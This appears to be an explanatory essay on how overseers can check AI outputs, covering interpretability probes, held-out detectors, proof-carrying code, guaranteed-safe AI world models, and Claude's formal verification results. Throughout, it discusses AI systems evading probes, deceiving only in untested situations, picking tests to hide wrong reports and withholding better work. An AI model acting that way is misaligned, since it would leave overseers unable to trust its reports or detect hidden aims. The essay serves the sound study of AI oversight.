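The complete system made 58% fewer false statements than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false statements in the first place, 35 from inserting retractions and corrections into the text as the model wrote it, and 13 from resolving the flagged claims. These figures also relied on the probes choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction, so most of the improvement required them to keep running after training.

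Goodfire adds that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that a probe trained on the frozen model could still detect false statements in the trained one. This is evidence that training on a report doesn't always make it unreliable. But researchers can notice if a probe for false statements fails, because they can check factual claims against outside sources. They have no comparable source for checking a model's motives.

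Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends this kind of research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). Nanda argues that gradient descent usually takes the easiest route, so if the model can do well by learning the behaviour developers want, a probe only has to be harder to evade than that behaviour is to learn. Nanda is more worried about regularly retraining the probe as the model trains, because this might teach the model to represent information in ways that no simple probe can read.

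A reply to Nanda's post argues for a held-out detector, one that developers never use in training. If developers train on signs of bad behaviour in a model's internals and those signs disappear, the behaviour may be gone or may only be harder to see. A held-out detector could help them tell which has happened.

Goodfire suggests something similar, with fast tools for training and slower, more thorough ones for testing. It concedes that the tools can only be so independent if they all rely on the same assumptions about how networks store information. In the earlier calculation, a lack of independence could raise the number of wrong reports that get through from 9 to as many as 90. Nanda also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as a final test, and says it's unclear whether a new probe would work on a model trained against an old one.

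### Checks that don't depend on the reporter

A reviewer can test a report without trusting whatever produced it. The table compares four ways to do this:

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Run the solution | Its outputs on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and how the solution works |
| Change one part | Whether that part has the reported effect on the tested inputs | Effects that appear only on other inputs |
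| Predict new behaviour | Whether the report holds beyond the cases used to write it | False accounts that make the same predictions |
| Prove a property | That the property holds for every input the proof covers | Anything the property leaves out |

All four lose much of their value if the reporter chooses the tests, because it can then avoid the cases where its report is wrong.

Running the solution is usually the easiest check, but it is unlikely to reveal behaviour that occurs only on rare inputs. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs on one random input in a million, a reviewer needs about three million tests. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, the reviewer needs about 5.5 × 10^19. The modified OneMax function has the same problem. Some behaviours also should not be triggered, even in a test. *Giving AIs safe motivations* points out that developers need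 AI systems to reject catastrophically dangerous options but can't safely test this directly.

Changing one part of the solution gives better evidence about how it works. If a report attributes a decision to a line of code, the reviewer can delete the line and see whether the decision changes. In the bin-packing program, deleting the adjustment would reverse the choice in the example above and expose the false comment. But if a program behaves abnormally only when its input is 7,319,402, deleting the branch that handles this number would have no effect on ordinary tests, and the reviewer might conclude that the branch does nothing. In neural networks, changing a part can also create activations that never normally occur, so the result may not show what the part usually does.

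A reviewer can test whether a report contains real information by using it to predict the solution's outputs on inputs that played no part in the search, then running the solution to check. Suppose the reviewer makes ten yes-or-no predictions from each of the same 1,000 reports. With an accurate report, all ten will be right. If predictions from a wrong report are no better than coin tosses, all ten will be right one time in 1,024, so only about one of the 900 wrong reports will pass.

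Most wrong reports will give better predictions than coin tosses, however, because ordinary behaviour is easy to predict. If each prediction from a wrong report has an independent 90% chance of being right, about 314 of the 900 will pass, more than three times the number of accurate reports. Reducing wrong reports to less than 1% of those that pass would take 65 such predictions. A few predictions that most people would get wrong without the report are a better test than many easy ones. The bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues found passed a test of this kind.

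The new cases also have to stay out of the search. If the search gets feedback on which reports pass and can try again, it will start to select reports that pass on those cases too.

Proof is the only one of the four checks that can cover every input, including the rare ones. A commenter on Flint's essay pointed out that someone with a formal proof that a program sorts can rely on the program without understanding its code. But the reviewer must still understand the property that was proved. For example, if the property is only that the output is in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The property must also require the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the input.

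Sorting is easy to define this way, but many things people want from an AI system are not. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* separates asking what one part of a model does from asking whether a dangerous property exists anywhere in the model. Reviewers can often answer the first question with experiments on that part. The second is much harder, because a deceptive model might misbehave only in situations that its developers can't simulate. To rule this out with a proof, someone would have to define misbehaviour precisely and show that it never occurs in the actual system, even in situations that nobody can test.

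## Could oversight of capable AI rely on explicit outputs?

People overseeing a capable AI system could use explicit structure in two ways. They could build the system itself from parts that people can read, such as rules, short programs and causal models. Or they could let an opaque system search for a solution and deploy only an explicit product that has passed a check. In Flint's sorting example, a neural network could search for a sorting method by any means, as long as it wrote the method as a program and people deployed only the program.

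### What each plan needs

Building the whole system from explicit parts requires parts that perform as well as neural networks. Small readable models often do on tabular data, but they do poorly on images and language, and sparse transformers need far more computation than dense ones. People would also have to check how a huge number of parts work together, and they might still miss some combined effects even though every part is visible.

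Deploying only a checked product avoids much of the loss of ability, because the search can use the best network available. For example, a network might design a controller for an electricity grid, producing 500 lines of code and a proof that no power line will carry more than its limit. The operators could then switch off the network that designed it and run the controller. This works only if the controller can do the job without the network, people define precisely what the controller must do, and the network has no influence over the checker.

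The check does not cover the network's behaviour. During the search, the network may have access to computers, data and people, and a proof about the controller doesn't show how the network used them. The network could also hand over a mediocre controller after finding a better one, and the proof would still be valid. Many jobs don't end in a product. An agent that answers customers or negotiates contracts has to keep running, so people would need to check each of its actions.

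### Code that carries its own proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose in *Provably safe systems* that AI discover useful algorithms and knowledge, then write them as proof-carrying code. Such code comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. A worldwide industry standard would then require powerful hardware to run only code whose proof passes a check.

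The deployed code would generally not be a neural network, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that avoiding neural networks need not reduce performance. They think networks are powerful because gradient descent can train them, not because they are hard to read, so ordinary code could run a good algorithm just as efficiently once training has found it.

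MIPS, a method for converting networks into programs, often failed even on small networks, which gives some reason to doubt that oversight could rely on explicit outputs. Tegmark and Omohundro also concede that a system may need roughly human-level intelligence before it can write all its own knowledge as code, and that some researchers think this would be too late. They also suggest having a separate AI system extract the code from the trained network.

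An untrusted AI system can safely write the proofs because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, yet a 300-line program can check any proof in Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, in time proportional to the proof's length. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) adds that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. A search that selects proofs for passing a sound checker can return only valid ones, whereas selecting explanations for being convincing can favour false ones. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let AI write the code and the proof but not the checker, and humans would remain responsible for the specification, with AI's help.

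The proposal would extend the same idea to physical devices. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, would make a sequence only with a proof that the sequence was safe, and a drone would fly only with a proof about its flight. Secure hardware inside each device would check the proof and detect tampering.

Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of assumptions has a proof from those assumptions. They reason that because a computer has finitely many states, if no proof of safety exists, there must be some way to violate safety, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it.

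A safe computer therefore has a proof of safety in principle, but the proof may be far too long to find. The obvious proof checks every state, and a machine with only 1,000 bits of memory has about 10^301 of them. Even with a proof, people may have chosen the wrong property to prove.

### Adding a model of the world

A proof about a program's outputs doesn't establish what those outputs will do to the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, therefore combine three components:

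- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier provides a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For the electricity grid, the world model would describe how demand, weather and broken equipment affect the flow of power. The specification might allow a line to be overloaded at most once in a thousand years, and the verifier would calculate whether the controller meets that limit.

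Dalrymple and colleagues think tests alone can't justify enough confidence in dangerous systems. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Their approach can give a guarantee about an AI system even if nobody can read the system, as long as the world model and the specification are sound. It therefore needs explicit structure in the world model and the specification rather than in the AI system.

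They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. Level 1 is a black-box simulator learned from data. At level 2, a machine learns causal models, and people test them against models from the scientific literature. At level 3, experts audit the causal models completely. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical laws, and level 5 requires the specification to hold in every possible world. Levels 2 and 3 would have the same problems as causal discovery. For example, a guarantee for the building's heating system could be worthless if it relied on the graph with the reversed arrow.

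Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who co-wrote the paper, proposes using a neural network to estimate how probable each of many theories is, given the data, instead of relying on a single model. Suppose a theory that is 90% likely implies that an action is harmless, and another that is 10% likely implies that it would be disastrous. A system that used only the likelier theory would allow the action, but one that used both would calculate a 10% risk and could block it.

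Bengio calls the resulting system Scientist AI. It would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own, and it could act as a guardrail that blocks another system's risky actions. In 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. Scientist AI's theories could be explicit, but the network that estimates their probabilities would be opaque. Dalrymple and colleagues note that calculating these probabilities exactly is usually impossible, and they expect the estimates to improve with more computation. More computation would not help if the true theory were not among those the network could consider.

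David Dalrymple also designed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme aims to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that uses world models and proofs to check what other AI systems do in particular fields, such as running an electricity grid. Restricting the gatekeeper to particular fields makes the world model and the specification easier to write.

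### When the model or the specification is wrong

The most common objection to these proposals is that a correct proof can rest on a wrong description of the world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe general intelligence is feasible and warns that the next revision of physics could make a proof irrelevant. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current physics is extremely accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that the specification can forbid a system from leaving those conditions. But they accept that physics alone can't answer many safety questions. Whether a molecule is toxic, for instance, depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn by observation.

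Critics also argue that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. One is that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan of n steps that is safe according to the model should be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If the error probability is one in a thousand per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is about 90%, but for 1,000 steps it is only 37%. To guarantee a 99% chance over 1,000 steps, the error probability would have to be about one in 100,000. The calculation also assumes that people know how often the model is wrong. A planner that searches for high-scoring actions may favor those that lead to situations where the model is wrong, so an error rate measured under ordinary conditions could be far too low.

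Their next reply is that an AI can take over only if it can make complicated plans that work, which would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is a good answer to the claim that no accurate model could exist, but it doesn't show that people could read or audit such a model, because the AI's model might exist only in its weights.

Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so they are easier to criticize. But people can read a model and still fail to notice what it lacks, as with the board-game program that left out a tiebreak rule and passed its tests.

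Human behaviour is an especially difficult part of any world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could list everything a person might do, instead of predicting what each person will do. The verifier would then have to show that the system is safe in every case. A self-driving car, for example, would have to be safe whether a pedestrian stops, walks or runs. However, the system may become too cautious to be useful, since people might do almost anything.

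The specification may be harder to get right than the world model. Engineers routinely write specifications for aircraft controllers and medical devices, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a rule against a chatbot ever giving "harmful" advice is much harder to specify. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm, but the concept is vague and people disagree about borderline cases. Whether advice causes harm also depends on many facts about the person and the world. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot believes is harmful would avoid modelling those facts, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs.

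They suggest using several specifications at once, or replacing a vague concept with something easier to define. In medical research, a specification could limit how dangerous a proposed molecule may be to people. They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep seeking a higher score. These suggestions are reasonable for narrow tasks. For general ones, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that no concise set of mathematical rules captures morality well, and that the question of what to align AI with is the most neglected part of the centre's work.

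### Proofs for 123 software libraries

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two hardest steps were writing the code and proving it correct. People had done both for seL4, the core of an operating system, but its verification took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Anthropic and its partner Theorem used the language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, after fixing bugs in some of them.

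The project started from fuzz tests, which run software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can show only that the inputs it tried didn't crash the software. The project turned each test into a formal specification, and Claude had to prove that no allowed input could cause a crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 tests and all inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, too many to test individually.

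OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines in the proof language Rocq. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text files.

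The guarantee covers crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, but for most of the libraries it doesn't cover whether the answer is right. An image library that returned the wrong picture without crashing would satisfy it. One exception is Linux's version of the compression library zlib, which Claude proved follows its published standard. The proofs also apply only to the parts of each library that the tests use, and only to programs that do one thing at a time.

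They also assume a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor much less common than x86. Eight days later, Leip (2026) announced a proof that covers a Linux program on an x86 processor from start to finish, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. Both projects verified compiled code, so their proofs don't depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

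*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million runs of another verified program, whose developers had proved it correct in Lean. The runs revealed no memory errors in the program's own code, but they did reveal two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered. One was in the runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need.

These results suggest that proofs are becoming much easier to produce, but that deciding what to prove isn't getting much easier. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who asked a model to describe a piece of software formally and obtained 16 sets of bug fixes from a few short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that it doesn't establish that the software is correct, because the model also wrote the formal description. If that description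 is wrong, the proof is about something other than the real program.

People therefore have to read the specification themselves, which can take longer than the rest of the project. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the team spent most of its time on the definitions and theorem statements. Claude's versions worked but were cluttered, and auditors had to compare every line with the original paper. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but isn't reassured when a system is called "formally verified", because people use the phrase for very different guarantees.

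### Checked results that nobody understands

The difference between checking a result and understanding it is clearest in mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Claude wrote the proof in 11 days, largely without help. It contains 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. At one line a second for eight hours a day, reading it would take about 15 months.

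Nobody has to read those lines to trust the result, because the theorem fits in one sentence and a small program checks the proof. Mathematicians also understood the theorem already, because Andrew Wiles had published a 129-page proof in 1995. But when an AI system is the first to prove something, the only proof may be one that nobody understands yet.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists object for this reason to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they see solving a problem as only a "tool and proxy" for understanding. In their view, understanding used to follow because mathematicians spent years discussing a new proof, simplifying it and connecting it to other work. The medalists complain that companies often rush to announce solutions without isolating the new ideas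 or writing them up properly. They also think AI could improve mathematical understanding if people chose to use it that way.

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen argues that what counts as mathematical understanding has always changed, and that some human proofs are already too long for any one person to absorb. A whole community may have to interpret an AI system's output, as it does with those proofs.

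Mathematicians did this successfully with AlphaEvolve's hypercube program. The declaration is an opinion and doesn't measure how often such work succeeds. Still, its signatories are among the people best able to read a difficult proof, so their concern is relevant to anyone who expects reviewers to keep up with AI systems by reading their output.

A proof that nobody understands is good enough for oversight if the theorem covers everything people care about. Understanding matters when the theorem leaves something out. For example, an engineer who knows why a grid controller is safe can often tell whether it will remain safe after someone adds a new type of power station. Without that knowledge, the engineer would have to update the world model and wait for a new proof, and might not realize that the old proof no longer applies.

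### Harm that comes from how parts interact

Reviewers can also read every part of a system and miss a harm that occurs only when the parts run together. Suppose a payment program has two functions. One splits large payments into pieces of less than $10,000 to process them in batches. The other sends any payment below $10,000 without approval. A reviewer could reasonably accept both, since each does what its documentation describes, but together they can send a million dollars without anyone's approval.

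The researcher at ARC makes a similar argument about deceptive AI systems. A single neuron can't deceive anyone, so an inspector who examined a network one neuron at a time would never find deception, even if it were there. Deception, like any other kind of thinking, depends on how the components interact. Inspecting a system piece by piece therefore works only if the pieces can't "conspire", which the researcher tries to make precise by requiring them to be independent as well as simple.

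Checking combinations quickly becomes impractical. A program with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and a harmful behaviour may need more than three parts. A proof about the whole program avoids this problem. In the payment example, it would be impossible to prove that nobody can receive more than $10,000 in a day without approval, and the failed proof would lead reviewers to the fault. But someone would first have to think of checking that property.

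Explicit code can also be deliberately hard to understand. Most cryptographers believe any program can be rewritten so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights hid an algorithm in this way, trying to find it by examining the finished network could be hopeless. ARC therefore wants to watch the training process and record each piece of structure as it forms.

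It would use that structure to estimate how often a network would behave catastrophically, even if nobody had ever seen it do so. ARC's rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. In one of its examples, each whole number up to 2^30 (about a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score.

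Suppose we check 1,000 of 2^30 numbers, and 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, for a total of 40. Ordinary sampling divides 40 by 1,000 and estimates an average of 0.04, which assumes that the unchecked numbers are like the checked ones. ARC's estimator starts by assuming that the two scores are equally common and that one number's score gives no information about another's. It therefore counts each unchecked number as zero and divides 40 by 2^30, which gives about 0.00000004.

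The estimator can be badly wrong if its starting assumption is wrong. ARC hopes that some structure always explains the error in such cases, and that people can add it to the estimator. This is still a research programme. The researcher admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of adding structure this way, and that its methods have mostly involved simple, well-defined inputs instead of real users' requests.

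### Which oversight tasks explicit outputs can serve

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Developers often use one model to monitor another by reading its reasoning and actions, so other evidence becomes more valuable when less of that reasoning is visible. A proof or a short program is just as easy to check if the model doesn't show how it found it.

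How much of the gap such outputs can fill depends on the task:

| Oversight task | Can explicit outputs serve it now? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out crashes and memory errors in software | Yes, for a modelled machine and a limited input size | The property is easy to define, and proofs are becoming cheap |
| Confirm a mathematical result | Yes | A small program checks the proof, and people can check the statement |
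| Review a formula or short program for a narrow job | Yes, if it runs without the network that wrote it | Reviewers can calculate its limits and test it on new cases |
| Stop an agent from taking particular actions | Partly | Rules cover only the actions that people thought to list |
| Keep a machine or power grid within safe limits | Partly | The guarantee is only as good as the world model |
| Prevent harmful advice | No | Harm is hard to define formally and depends on the person and the situation |
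| Detect hidden aims in a large network | No | No report describes a whole large network accurately |
| Tell whether a system withheld better work | No | A valid product doesn't reveal what the system left out |

Developers can sometimes change a job so that explicit outputs cover more of it. They could ask an agent to write a script that updates a company's database, then check the script and run it themselves, instead of giving the agent direct control. They could, for example, prove that the script never deletes a customer's record. This adds delay, and it works only when people can decide in advance what the script should do. It doesn't work for a conversation, a negotiation or an emergency, where each step depends on what has just happened and the network has to keep running.
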